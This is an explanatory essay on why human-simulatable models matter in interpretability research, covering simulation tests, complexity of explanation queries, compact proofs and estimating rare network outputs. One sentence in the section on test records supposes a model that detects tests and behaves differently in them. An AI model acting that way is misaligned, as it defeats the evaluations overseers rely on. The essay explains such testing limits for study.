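# Why human-simulatable models matter when computers can run any model

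## What does it mean for a person to simulate a model?

In machine learning, a model is a function that takes an input, such as the details on a loan application, and returns an output, such as "approve" or "refuse". The output depends on the input and on a set of numbers called parameters, which a training procedure chooses so that the model's outputs fit past examples. A small model may have a handful of parameters, while the large language models behind chatbots have billions. Interpretability research tries to make such models, or the reasons for their individual outputs, understandable to people.

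Suppose a lender decides on applications with a model that uses four facts about the applicant. Each fact counts as 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false, and the model adds them up with weights:

score = 2 × (income above the line) + 1 × (two years in the job) + 1 × (no missed payments) − 2 × (past default)

The model outputs "approve" if the score is at least 2 and "refuse" otherwise. Its parameters are the four weights and the threshold of 2. The payment record covers only current debts, so an applicant can have both a clean record and an old default.

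To simulate a model is to work out its output for a given input without having the model run. Interpretability researchers have treated it as a mark of a good model, or of a good explanation, that a person can do this. It is puzzling that anyone would want it, because a computer can run this model in a tiny fraction of a second, without mistakes, for a million applicants in a row. A person simulating the model would at best get the same answer, and would still be reading the applicant's form when the computer finished.

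The puzzle is harder for large models. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) points out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, since a computer can reproduce every output from them, yet people can hardly simulate the model from its weights at all. It is not obvious what this complete and exact description lacks if a machine can already use it. Any answer depends on what "simulate" means, and researchers have used the word for two different abilities.

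### Working through every calculation

The stricter meaning comes from Lipton (2016). *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* tried to sort out what researchers meant when they called a model interpretable. Lipton separated transparency, which concerns how a model works, from post-hoc explanation, which is information produced after training about why a model gave an output and need not describe the whole calculation. He suggested that a model is transparent in the strictest sense if a person can contemplate all of it at once. To meet this standard, a person given the input and the parameters should be able to step through every calculation that produces the output in reasonable time. Lipton called this property simulatability. The loan model clearly has it, since the calculation for one applicant takes four multiplications, three additions or subtractions and a comparison.

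A person can simulate a model in this sense without knowing what its numbers represent. Lipton treats that knowledge as part of a separate kind of transparency, decomposability, which requires every input, parameter and calculation to have an intuitive explanation. If the lender replaced the names of the four facts with the letters a, b, c and d, a person could still step through the loan model correctly without knowing that it concerned loans.

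Contemplating a whole model at once is also different from stepping through it, and the difference shows as models grow. In a decision tree, the answer to each yes-or-no question determines the next question, until the tree reaches an output. A full tree with twenty questions for every applicant has more than a million end points. Stepping through it for one applicant takes twenty easy comparisons, but nobody can hold the whole tree in mind. Lipton therefore allowed that simulatability may have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the length of the calculation for a single input. The two measures rise together for a weighted sum like the loan model, because every weight enters every calculation, but they can differ enormously for trees. A claim that people can simulate a certain tree is therefore incomplete unless it is clear which measure is meant.

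On Lipton's account, then, no family of models is inherently interpretable. Researchers commonly describe linear models (weighted sums), rule lists and decision trees as interpretable, and neural networks, which pass the input through successive layers of weighted sums, as opaque. Lipton replied that a linear model with very many inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a deep tree could be less transparent than a fairly compact neural network. For example, a small network can be easier to work through by hand than a large linear model. A network with the loan model's four inputs, one intermediate layer of three units and a single output has 19 parameters, and one pass through it takes 15 multiplications. A linear model with 10,000 nonzero inputs takes 10,000 multiplications.

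Without the phrase "reasonable time", the definition would exclude no model, because a person with enough scratch paper and time can carry out any algorithm that a computer can, as a commenter observed under Barnett's post *one way to think about ml transparency*. Lipton conceded that what counts as reasonable is subjective, but he thought the vagueness tolerable because human capacity is so limited that people could disagree by only several orders of magnitude. That range includes both a sum done in the head and an afternoon with a calculator, but it excludes any model with billions of parameters.

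Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable machine learning*, instead call a model simulatable if the person for whom the interpretation is intended can "internally simulate and reason about" its entire decision-making process for an arbitrary input. Under this definition, simulatability depends on the audience, who must be able to reason about the process as well as calculate its result. They call this a very strong constraint, which models can generally meet only when the inputs are few and the underlying relationship is simple. Their example is a list of seven if-then statements, derived from the records of 12,586 patients, that estimates a patient's risk of stroke within a year.

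### Predicting what the model will do

In the second meaning, a person simulates a model by predicting its answer, using any method. *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) argues that interpretability is needed because people have specified the problem incompletely, and it proposes measuring interpretability through experiments on people. Two of the experiments it sketches became standard tests.

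In forward simulation, a person sees an input and an explanation and must say what the model outputs. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input, its output and an explanation, and must say "what must be changed to change the method's prediction to a desired output". The explanation may be the model itself, written out in full, or a post-hoc explanation of a model too complicated to show. Either way, the score depends only on whether the person's answer is correct. Simulatability is then a matter of degree, measured by how accurately a given person can predict the model's outputs.

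The first example is forward simulation, with the loan rule itself as the explanation. An applicant has an income above the line and two years in the job, but has missed a payment and once defaulted. The score is 2 + 1 + 0 − 2 = 1, which is below 2, so the person should answer "refuse". This holds even if the applicant would have repaid the loan, because Doshi-Velez and Kim ask for the model's output whether or not it is right. Someone who answers "approve" because the applicant seems a good risk is judging the applicant instead of simulating the model.

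In counterfactual simulation, a person works out what would have to change for the model to give a different output. Suppose an applicant has been in the job for two years and has an income below the line, a missed payment and no default. The time in the job earns one point and nothing else adds or subtracts any, so the score is 1 and the output is "refuse". The model would approve the applicant with a clean payment record, which would bring the score to 2, or with an income above the line, which would bring it to 3. Another year in the job would change nothing, since the applicant already has that point.

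Later researchers have often changed the second test. They choose a change to the input themselves and ask what the model would then output, rather than asking the participant to find a change that alters the output. For example, they might ask what the model would output if the same applicant had a clean payment record. Two papers from one line of work show the shift. In *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?* (2018), the counterfactual task is still to identify which input changes would give a different output. In *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (2019), which Kim and Doshi-Velez co-wrote, the experimenter changes one feature of the input and the participant says whether the recommendation changes.

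Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, openly made the same substitution because it is easier to collect predictions about edited inputs on a large scale than to ask people to invent edits. Doshi-Velez and Kim's original definition allowed for this by including "and related variants" in brackets. The term "counterfactual simulation" now mostly refers to this variant. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines it as predicting behaviour on a changed input, and credits the distinction between the two tests to Hase and Bansal.

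The two versions differ in difficulty. A person who can say what happens on any changed input can, in principle, find a change that works by trying one after another. With the loan model's four facts, that takes a minute. With forty facts, there are 40 single changes and 780 pairs to try, so the person needs some idea of where to look. A person who knows one change that works may still know little about the effects of other changes. A refused borrower, the example in *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (2024), might well care more about the original question, because nobody has yet told them which change to consider.

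The newer version does make it easier to measure how much an explanation helps, because predictions can be compared with and without it. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) does this in two phases. The predictor first sees the original input, the model's output on it and a changed input, and predicts the model's output on the changed input. It then predicts again with the explanation added, and any gain in accuracy is due to the explanation. In the loan case, a person first learns that an applicant with only the job was refused, and must guess whether adding a clean payment record would change the decision. The person then sees the rule and can work out the answer.

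Forward simulation needs its own safeguard, because an explanation can reveal the model's output. If the explanation reads "refused, because the score was 1", the reader can report the output without having learned anything about the model. Hase and Bansal noted that many explanation methods reveal the output this way, and that three earlier studies had used the same cases for explaining and testing. In their own tests, they had people study explanations of some inputs and predict the outputs for others.

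### Why one ability does not bring the other

A person can predict a model without knowing its mechanism. A loan officer who has never seen the weights might watch many decisions and settle on a rule of thumb: the model approves people with an income above the line and no default, and refuses everybody else. This rule gives the right output for 14 of the 16 possible combinations of the four facts. It wrongly predicts refusal for applicants who lack the income but have the job, the clean record and no default, and for applicants who have a default but also all three points in their favour. Both score exactly 2, so the model approves them. A forward simulation test on ordinary applicants might include neither combination, and the officer would then predict every decision correctly.

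Most people can attempt only this kind of prediction with a large language model. Chen and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "yes" when asked whether eagles can fly and explains that all birds can fly. A reader will expect it to answer "yes" for penguins too. The reader makes this prediction without calculating anything, and it may be wrong, but it is definite enough that anyone can check it by running the model.

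In the reverse case, a clerk receives the loan model with the names removed, as weights of 2, 1, 1 and −2 on the letters a to d, and correctly works out the sum for one applicant after another. By Lipton's definition the clerk can simulate the model, but the clerk may still not have noticed its pattern. An applicant without a default needs either the income or both of the other points, and an applicant with a default needs all three. Someone who has noticed this can answer most questions about changed inputs immediately, without redoing the sum. Barnett's post similarly distinguishes following an algorithm's steps from knowing it well enough to carry it out on a blank sheet of paper.

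Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) came close to testing the clerk's situation in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*. They recruited 1,000 people online and gave them small models trained on invented data, whose inputs were labelled only with letters. For a neural network, participants filled in a worksheet with a blank for each product and sum until they reached a "yes" or "no". They then had to give the output for a slightly altered input. They could see their earlier figures but had no blanks for redoing the calculation. The researchers balanced the cases so that guessing would be right half the time on both questions.

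Of the 930 people in the final sample, 556 got the network's output right on the original input and 499 on the altered input. The second result is statistically indistinguishable from guessing. With decision trees, where a changed input only means following the branches again, the figures were 717 and 719. The two abilities were still somewhat related for the network, since 337 people answered both questions correctly, about three in five of those who got the original input right. The other two in five had carried out every calculation in the model correctly, judging by their final answers, but got the output wrong after a small change to the input. Some of them may have been unwilling to repeat a long calculation without a worksheet, and the study cannot separate that from a failure to see how the network behaves.

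## What can running a model not tell you?

A computer could have found the network's outputs for the altered inputs in Slack and colleagues' test by running the network again. One run of any model, from the loan rule to a large language model, gives its output on a particular input. If people only wanted to know that output, they would have little reason to simulate a model or to care what happens inside it.

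People often want to know something about many inputs at once. A regulator may ask whether a lender's model would ever approve somebody with a past default. A refused applicant may ask for the smallest change that would have led to approval, and a lawyer may ask which facts about the applicant were enough to determine the decision, whatever the other facts had been. The answers depend on what the model does with inputs nobody has tried yet.

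If the model is small, a computer can try every possible input. The loan model has only 16. A model with 40 yes/no facts has about 1.1 trillion, which would take about 13 days at a million runs a second. A model with 60 facts would take about 36,500 years. Each extra fact doubles the work, so a computer a thousand times faster can handle only about ten more facts in the same time.

For the loan rule, the regulator's question takes one sum to answer. A past default subtracts 2 and the other three facts can add at most 4, so the best possible score is 2, which just meets the threshold. The model can therefore approve someone with a past default, but only if all three other facts are in that person's favour. The same method works for a weighted sum with 60 facts. With one fact fixed, running every combination would still take some 18,000 years, but adding up the positive weights takes a fraction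 of a second. This method works because each fact moves the score by the same amount, whatever the other facts are. In a neural network, a fact may raise the score in one combination and lower it in another, so you can't get the highest possible score from a single sum.

### What a clean test record is worth

Testers who cannot try every input can try a random sample. If a model fails on a fraction p of inputs, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives roughly 3/n when n is large, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So if the model passes all n tests, a tester can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about 3/n. For example, passing 3,000 tests puts the rate below 1 in 1,000. The calculation doesn't depend on the model's size or type, and the tester never has to look inside the model.

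The bound is less reassuring when failures are rare but serious. Showing that the failure rate is below one in a million takes three million tests without a failure, and a model with that failure rate would still fail about ten times a day if it answered ten million requests a day. The bound also holds only for inputs from the same distribution as the test inputs. A lender that tests its model on last year's applicants learns little about how the model will handle a new kind of applicant this year, and less about how it will handle someone who deliberately searches for an input that fools it. The bound also doesn't hold if the model detects tests and behaves differently in them.

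Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied ways to estimate probabilities too small for random sampling to detect. They used small transformers, the kind of neural network behind current language models. One approach, importance sampling, draws more of the inputs that are likely to produce the rare output and then corrects for the extra draws. Another extrapolates from the numbers inside the network on ordinary inputs. Their employer, the Alignment Research Center, researches the theory of AI alignment. Its online summary of the work, *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, reports that both approaches beat plain sampling and that importance sampling did best. But importance sampling depends on finding inputs that produce the rare output. Where that is intractably hard, extrapolation remains an option.

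### Which questions are hard for which models

The regulator's sum took advantage of the model's form. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) bases a definition on this kind of advantage. Under this definition, one class of models is more interpretable than another for a given question if the question belongs to a lower class of computational difficulty for the first than for the second. The paper compares three classes of model with yes/no inputs and outputs. A perceptron is a weighted sum with a threshold, so the loan model is one. A free binary decision diagram is a decision tree whose branches may rejoin, but no path tests the same fact twice. A multilayer perceptron is a neural network with at least one layer between input and output.

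They call their questions explainability queries. One of these, the minimum-change query, is whether changing at most k facts can alter the loan model's output. This is Doshi-Velez and Kim's original counterfactual test with a limit on the number of facts changed.

A sufficient reason is a set of the applicant's facts that guarantees the output whatever the other facts are. For an applicant with all three points and no default, the income and the absence of a default are sufficient together but not separately. One query is whether a given set of facts is a sufficient reason, and a harder one is whether a sufficient reason with at most k facts exists. The last query is how many of the inputs that share certain facts the model accepts. The loan model accepts five of the eight possible applicants without a default and one of the eight with a default.

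Barceló and colleagues obtained these results:

| Query | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | Multilayer perceptrons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can at most k changes alter the output? | polynomial time | polynomial time | NP-complete |
| Is this set of facts a sufficient reason? | polynomial time | polynomial time | coNP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k facts? | NP-complete | polynomial time | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
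| How many inputs with these facts does the model accept? | polynomial time | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Polynomial time" means that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which usually makes it manageable. For an NP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed solution, but nobody knows a method that always finds one quickly, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. For a coNP-complete problem, a computer can quickly check a proposed counterexample. Computer scientists believe that Σ₂ᵖ-complete problems are harder still, and that #P-complete counting problems are harder than all of these.

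The fast methods resemble the regulator's sum. To find the smallest change for a perceptron, a computer ranks the facts by how far flipping each would push the score towards the other output, then flips the top k and checks the output. For a decision diagram, it starts at the end points and works backwards, recording at each branching point the fewest changes that lead to a different output.

Neural networks allow no such method in general, because they can represent any logical formula. A unit that adds up n inputs that are each 0 or 1, subtracts n − 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative is a logical "and", since it outputs 1 only if every input is 1. Units for "or" and "not" are just as easy to build. Checking whether any input makes such a network output 1 therefore means checking whether a logical formula has a solution, which is the standard example of an NP-complete problem.

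These results support the common view that linear models and trees are more interpretable than neural networks, but some questions are hard even for these simpler models. Finding the smallest sufficient reason, meaning the fewest facts that guarantee the result, is NP-complete even for ordinary decision trees. A person can follow a large tree's twenty questions for one applicant in a minute, yet a computer may be unable to find those facts. Counting is hard for perceptrons, though less so than the table suggests. Barceló and colleagues show that a computer can quickly approximate the count for a perceptron, or find it exactly if the weights are small whole numbers. Under standard assumptions, it can do neither for multilayer perceptrons.

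A later paper, *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024), studies the largest change to an input that leaves the output the same. In its example, a hiring model rejects only applicants who want both part-time work and a monthly salary of at least $5,000. Someone who applied for full-time work on site at a lower salary would have got the job even if they had asked for remote work and the higher salary. Finding the largest such change is easy for perceptrons and decision diagrams but NP-complete for multilayer perceptrons. The same is true of finding the smallest change that flips the output.

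Even models made of if-then rules can be hard for a computer to explain. Ordyniak, Paesani and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining Decisions in ML Models*, considered decision sets, which give one output if any of their rules applies and the other output if none does. If the rules approve applicants, finding a change that would get an approved applicant refused means finding an applicant to whom no rule applies. This is NP-hard (at least as hard as any NP-complete problem) even when every rule is short. For a single decision tree, a computer can quickly find a sufficient reason in which every fact is needed, though it may not be the smallest one. This becomes hard when many trees vote on the output, as in the widely used random forests. Ordyniak and colleagues also show that all these problems become manageable for a vote among trees when the trees are few and small, and for decision sets when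 there are few sets with few rules each.

The advantage of simple models can also disappear when the question concerns only realistic inputs. A sufficient reason has to hold whatever the other facts are, including combinations that never occur, such as an applicant aged 19 with thirty years in the job. To exclude these, a computer needs a second model that identifies realistic inputs. In *Hard to Explain*, Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024) proved that if the second model is a neural network, each of the three queries they examined (smallest change, smallest sufficient reason and counting) becomes as hard for a decision diagram or a perceptron as for a neural network. Finding the smallest change for a perceptron becomes NP-complete even if the second model is only another perceptron. The queries are easier when both models are decision diagrams, because a computer can efficiently combine the two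 into one.

These results concern the worst case, as both Barceló and colleagues and Amir and colleagues acknowledge. If the usual assumptions hold, the theorems rule out a method that is fast for every neural network, but they don't establish how hard the question is for the network a lender has trained. For a network with the loan model's four inputs, 16 runs are enough to answer every query in the table. A large trained network may also have regularities that make a particular question easy, if someone can find them.

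### Proofs that use a model's mechanism

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, tried to use such regularities. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out from a network's weights what algorithm it has learned. The researchers trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest, a task they call Max-of-K, with K equal to 4. They then tried to prove a minimum accuracy for each network over all possible inputs.

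The brute-force proof consists of running the network on every sequence of four numbers. This is feasible because there are only about 16.8 million sequences, and it gives the exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. If each sequence had ten numbers, there would be as many sequences as there are inputs to a model with 60 yes/no facts, and running the network on all of them would take 36,500 years at a million runs a second.

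To do better, the researchers examined how the networks find the largest number. Each network is a transformer with one attention head, which sets how much weight each number in the input receives. The head gives any number about 3.4 times as much weight as a number one smaller, almost regardless of the order of the sequence. The network then copies the number with the most weight to the output.

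A first shortcut uses only part of this. The head takes a weighted average, so a mixture of several smaller numbers cannot push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. The proof therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. The researchers call this the cubic proof, because the computation it needs grows with the cube of how many different numbers can appear. Sequences of ten numbers would take only about six times as much computation as sequences of four.

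Some proofs are even shorter and rely on the whole mechanism. For example, they replace the large table of attention weights with a simple approximation in which only the size of a number matters. Wherever the approximation leaves something out, the proof has to allow for the worst effect the missing part could have.

| Proof | Arithmetic operations | Average guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Brute force | about 140 trillion | 99.92% |
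| Cubic | about 34 million | 95.3% |
| Sub-cubic, best version | about 2 million | 70.2% |
| Sub-cubic, without one refinement | about 2 million | 34.9% |

The cubic proof takes about four million times less computation than brute force, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. Cutting the computation by another factor of about 16 lowers the guarantee by another 25 points. The networks are equally accurate in every case, so the lost points measure what the shorter proof fails to capture.

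The refinement missing from the last row shows how easily a proof's guarantee can be weakened. Suppose the proof's author wants the lowest possible value of a sum of two terms that both depend on the same number in the input. Finding the lowest value of each term separately takes little compute, but the result may rely on the number being 5 in one term and 60 in the other. If the second term depends mostly on the shared number, the author can move its average for each value of that number into the first term, which removes most of the inconsistency. This refinement alone doubled the guaranteed accuracy.

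Gross and colleagues also compared networks under proofs of the same length. The better the simple approximation fitted a network's real attention weights, the higher the accuracy they could prove for that network. Such a proof therefore tests an explanation as well as a network, because an explanation of the mechanism that is wrong or leaves too much out gives a poor bound. In *Evaluating Explanations*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) consider compact proofs promising, partly because they reflect many of the qualities that philosophers of science look for in an explanation. Jaburi has a stake in the method, having written the text of one of the proofs.

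The method had trouble with small errors, even in a network with a single layer. The table of attention weights is the product of several smaller tables, and the researchers approximated each of these separately. Each approximation was close, but they had no account of how the leftover errors combine, so the proof had to assume the worst combination. This was orders of magnitude larger than the real error and made the guarantee useless. Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short, human-readable explanation for why such errors don't build up from layer to layer. They suggest giving up certainty and estimating the typical effect of the errors instead of the worst.

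### Estimating behaviour from the weights

The Alignment Research Center, which funded that project, has since made estimates of this kind its main goal. For safety reasons, it wants to know how often a network would do something catastrophic, even if this is far too rare to show up in tests. The center's *Competing with sampling* gives an example. Suppose a catastrophe happens only if three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of catastrophe is then one in 10¹⁸, and testers would need about 10¹⁸ random runs to estimate it. Someone who knows that the conditions are independent can estimate each separately with about a million runs and multiply the results.

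The organisation's central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is that for every network and any setting of its weights, there should be an explanation, not much longer than the weights themselves, from which an algorithm can estimate the network's average output as accurately as random sampling could in the same time. The algorithm has to deduce its estimate from the network's structure. If a hundred sampled inputs all give the output 1, random sampling would put the average close to 1, but the algorithm may count only those hundred unless the structure gives a reason to expect 1 elsewhere. The conjecture is not fully formal, since the organisation has no exact definition of "deduce". The organisation aims only to match sampling in general because some networks may have no helpful structure, but it hopes to do much better on trained networks, which have plenty.

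We can illustrate such an estimate with the loan model. If each of the four facts is true of half the applicants, independently of the others, we can calculate from the weights alone that the average score is 1 and the variance is 2.5. Scores are whole numbers and approval starts at 2, so we can estimate the approval rate by finding how much of a bell curve with this average and variance lies above 1.5. This gives 37.6%, while the model actually approves 6 of the 16 possible applicants, or 37.5%. With only four facts, such a close match is partly luck, but we made the estimate without running the model.

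*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea to networks with several layers. Its algorithm starts with the distribution of the inputs and works out, layer by layer, the averages and variances of the numbers inside the network and how those numbers vary together. For greater accuracy, it also tracks higher-order statistics, called cumulants, that measure how far a distribution departs from a bell curve. In theory, for networks of a fixed depth and under certain conditions on the accuracy required, it matches the accuracy of sampling with 1/n of the computation, where n is the width of the network. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units, it beat sampling over a very wide range of amounts of computation, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage was larger for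 rarer events, where sampling is weakest.

These networks, however, had random weights and had not learned anything. Their inputs came from a distribution that the researchers could write down as a formula, which is possible for some board games and simulations but not for what people type into a chatbot. In *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the Alignment Research Center compares the result to part of the first step in a proof by induction, and expects the remaining step, from random to trained networks, to be much harder. The method shows that sampling is not always the best way to learn about a network's average behaviour, but it cannot yet replace sampling for the networks people use.

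### Structure that only a machine reads

All these results give a reason to want models with exploitable structure, but a computer can exploit it. Barceló and colleagues classify questions by how much computation an algorithm needs to answer them, and no person has to follow the algorithm's steps. In the Max-of-K study, people discovered the mechanism and designed the proofs, and a computer checked them. The guarantees would have been just as good if a program had found the same simplifications.

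The Alignment Research Center goes further and does not expect people to understand the structure at all. Only the estimating algorithm would have to process the explanation, which would be in a formal language and might be as large as the network and as incomprehensible to a person.

A model can have structure of this kind without being human-simulatable. Nobody can step through a weighted sum with 10,000 inputs in reasonable time, yet a computer can find the smallest change that flips its output by sorting 10,000 numbers. Conversely, a patient person may be able to apply a long set of short rules to each applicant, while a computer struggles to determine whether any possible applicant matches none of them. The need to answer questions about many inputs therefore does not explain why the reader of a model should be human.

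## Why do Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability by a human reader?

Doshi-Velez and Kim put a human reader into their definition of interpretability because a person may notice a problem that nobody had thought to look for. A computer can use a model's structure to answer a question only after somebody has asked the question. If a regulator wonders whether the loan model could approve someone with a past default, a program can find the answer. But if nobody has wondered how the model treats parents who have just returned to work, nobody will write a program to find out.

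Doshi-Velez and Kim define interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a ...". They took most of this wording from a dictionary entry for "interpret" and added "to a human". They don't say exactly what an explanation is, because they think nobody has yet found a formal definition, and they propose experiments to learn what people can understand. By their definition, a list of a large network's weights is not interpretable, even if it is complete and a program can use it well.

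### What nobody has written down

People usually want more than accuracy from a system. They may also want safety, fairness or privacy. Researchers have written formulas for some of these goals, including several definitions of fairness and privacy, and can build and test systems against them. Doshi-Velez and Kim agree that this work does not need interpretability.

Other wishes are harder to specify. Nobody can list every test a partly self-driving car should pass to count as safe, or every hidden factor that could make a credit score discriminatory. Training can only improve a quantity that someone has defined, and a test can only detect failures that someone has described. But a person who sees the system's reasoning can compare it with what they want, including things they had never put into words.

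For example, suppose the lender makes sure that its model ignores sex and ethnicity. A loan officer then reads the weights, sees that two years in the job earns a point, and thinks of a mother who went back to work six months ago. If her income is below the line and she has a clean record and no default, she scores 1 and doesn't get the loan. With two years in the job, she would have scored 2 and got it. The lender had no policy on career breaks, so none of its tests covered them. Once the officer has noticed the problem, the lender can decide whether this is acceptable, and a computer can count the applicants affected.

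Doshi-Velez and Kim use "incompleteness" to mean the gap between what people want and what they have specified, and distinguish it from uncertainty. Combined readings from several sensors may leave a missile's location uncertain, but engineers can quantify that uncertainty and calculate with it. A lender with few past borrowers is also uncertain about the right weights, and more records will reduce the uncertainty. But if the lender also cares whether borrowers go without food to make their payments, more repayment records won't help, because they contain nothing about food. Similarly, a tester who sees no failures in n random tests can put an upper limit on the failure rate, but only for failures the tester would recognise.

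Doshi-Velez and Kim describe five situations in which a problem is incompletely specified. In science, the goal is knowledge, but nobody can state completely what knowledge is, so scientists ask for explanations that they can turn into knowledge. In safety, engineers cannot list every situation in which a complex system may fail. In ethics, a person's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, and people do not anticipate some biases. For example, the developers of word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, did not intend to build in gender stereotypes, and people found them only afterwards. Objectives can also be mismatched, as when a clinical system aims to control cholesterol without considering whether patients will keep to the treatment. Two goals, such as privacy and accuracy, may also conflict. Even with a formula for each, people may not know exactly how much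 of one they must give up for the other, and may have to decide case by case.

The need for a human reader is stronger in some of the five cases than in others. Part of the safety problem is that there are too many inputs to try, and a program that exploits the model's structure can help with that. A person is needed when nobody can say in advance which outputs would be bad. In a trade-off, people have to make the choice, but they could make it from a chart showing how much accuracy is lost at each level of privacy, without knowing how any of the models work. The argument for a human reader is more convincing for ethics and mismatched objectives, where the reader supplies a standard that nobody has put into the system.

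Doshi-Velez and Kim also name ad servers, postal code sorting and aircraft collision avoidance as systems that need no explanation. They say this may be because a bad result has no serious consequences, or because people have studied the problem and tested the system in real use so thoroughly that they trust it despite its imperfections. A mistake in postal sorting only delays a letter. Mistakes in collision avoidance can kill people, so high stakes alone do not create a need for explanation. Opinions about which systems need explanation can change. Four years later, in *Machine Learning Techniques for Accountability*, Kim and Doshi-Velez (2021) gave narrowly targeted news and advertising as an area where the public had not yet agreed on what to allow.

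Lipton had already reached a similar conclusion by asking why people demand interpretability. The usual measures of a model's performance need only its outputs and the correct answers, so he reasoned that people who still ask for an interpretation probably want something these measures miss. He concluded that the demand arises when a model's formal objective, accuracy on test data, differs from what matters when the model is used. An employer, for instance, wants a hiring algorithm to find productive workers and also to be ethical and legal, but typically cannot train it directly for ethics or legality. This mismatch can also arise when a model is used under different conditions from those that produced its training data.

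People may want a readable model for other reasons, though. Aaron Bornstein (2016), in *Nautilus*, describes an insurance company that chose a rule-based model over a more accurate neural network. The IBM researcher who had offered the company both models said the clients could relate to the rules more. They may have sensed a risk that the accuracy figures didn't reflect, or just felt more comfortable. Lipton (2017), in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!*, complains that researchers often repeat such demands without asking what doctors or lenders want, or whether any model could provide it.

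### The asthma rule

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes a much-cited example of a reader noticing something, from a medical project of the mid-1990s. The researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. They trained several kinds of model on past patients' records, and neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, a network reached an AUC of 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum into a probability. AUC is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor, so guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

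Another method produced if-then rules, which were less accurate but easy to read. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, Caruana (2017) recalls that the method learned a rule that a history of asthma lowers a patient's chance of dying from pneumonia. The researchers asked the doctors about this. The doctors considered asthma a serious risk factor, but after some thought they said the pattern was probably real. People with asthma pay attention to their breathing and seek help early, and hospitals usually sent those with pneumonia straight to intensive care. The treatment worked so well that they were less likely to die than other pneumonia patients.

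The rule was therefore true of the records, but if hospitals had used it to decide whom to admit, asthma patients might have lost the care that was keeping them alive.

Measuring accuracy on the records could not have revealed this. Suppose, to use invented figures, that 5% of asthma patients with pneumonia die when they receive intensive care, and that 20% would die at home. The test records come from the same hospitals as the training records, so their asthma patients also received intensive care and about 5% died. A model that predicts 5% for these patients therefore scores better on the test than one that predicts 20%, even though a doctor deciding whether to send them home needs the 20% figure. More records of the same kind would not change this ranking. The doctors could recognise the problem because they knew why so few asthma patients had died and what the hospitals planned to do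 with the predictions.

Caruana points out that the same pattern would be useful to an insurer predicting deaths under the usual care. Whether the model is right depends on its purpose, which isn't in the patients' records.

The researchers assumed that the neural networks had learned the asthma pattern too. They knew ways to fix this, such as retraining without asthma patients, but they rejected the networks because they could not tell what else might need fixing. For example, if pregnant women with pneumonia also received aggressive treatment, a network might have learned that pregnancy lowers the risk. The researchers went ahead only with models they could read, such as logistic regression. The logistic regression model had also learned that asthma lowers the risk, but they could correct this by changing a single weight.

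Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a newer kind of model on one of the old datasets, which covered 14,199 patients and 46 features. The model adds up a separate contribution from each feature and from ten pairs of features, and a reader can see each contribution as a graph or a heat map. Its AUC of 0.857 was the best of the five methods they compared. The asthma pattern appeared again, and the graphs showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also seemed to lower the risk, possibly for the same reason. The odd shape of another graph led them to discover that the dataset contained no heart rates between 40 and 120, apparently because whoever compiled it had entered zero for every normal rate.

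The evidence in this story has gaps. No hospital used the neural networks to decide on admissions, so nobody knows what harm they would have done. The researchers used what the other models had learned to infer what the networks had learned. The doctors responded to a single rule rather than simulating a whole model.

### Simulation as a test of understanding

If explanations are supposed to help people notice such things, the most direct way to evaluate one is to test whether it does. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this application-grounded evaluation. Experts use the explanation while doing all or part of the real task. In the pneumonia case, researchers could give doctors a model and count how many dangerous patterns they find. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend comparing the result with how well explanations written by people help others do the same task. These experiments are expensive and take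 up the experts' time.

Human-grounded evaluation also involves people, but the task is simpler and doesn't require experts. Participants might choose the better of two explanations, or take one of the two simulation tests, in which they predict the model's output or say what would change it. Functionally grounded evaluation involves no people. Researchers measure a proxy for interpretability, such as the depth of a decision tree, preferably after experiments with people have shown that the proxy is valid.

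In this scheme, simulation is a way to check whether somebody has understood an explanation, and the explanation itself serves another purpose. A teacher who asks a pupil to multiply 17 by 24 wants to test the pupil, so the question is useful even though a calculator could answer it. Similarly, an experimenter who asks a participant to predict a model's output already knows the output. It therefore doesn't matter that a computer could run the model faster, and this largely resolves the question of why anyone would want a person to simulate it.

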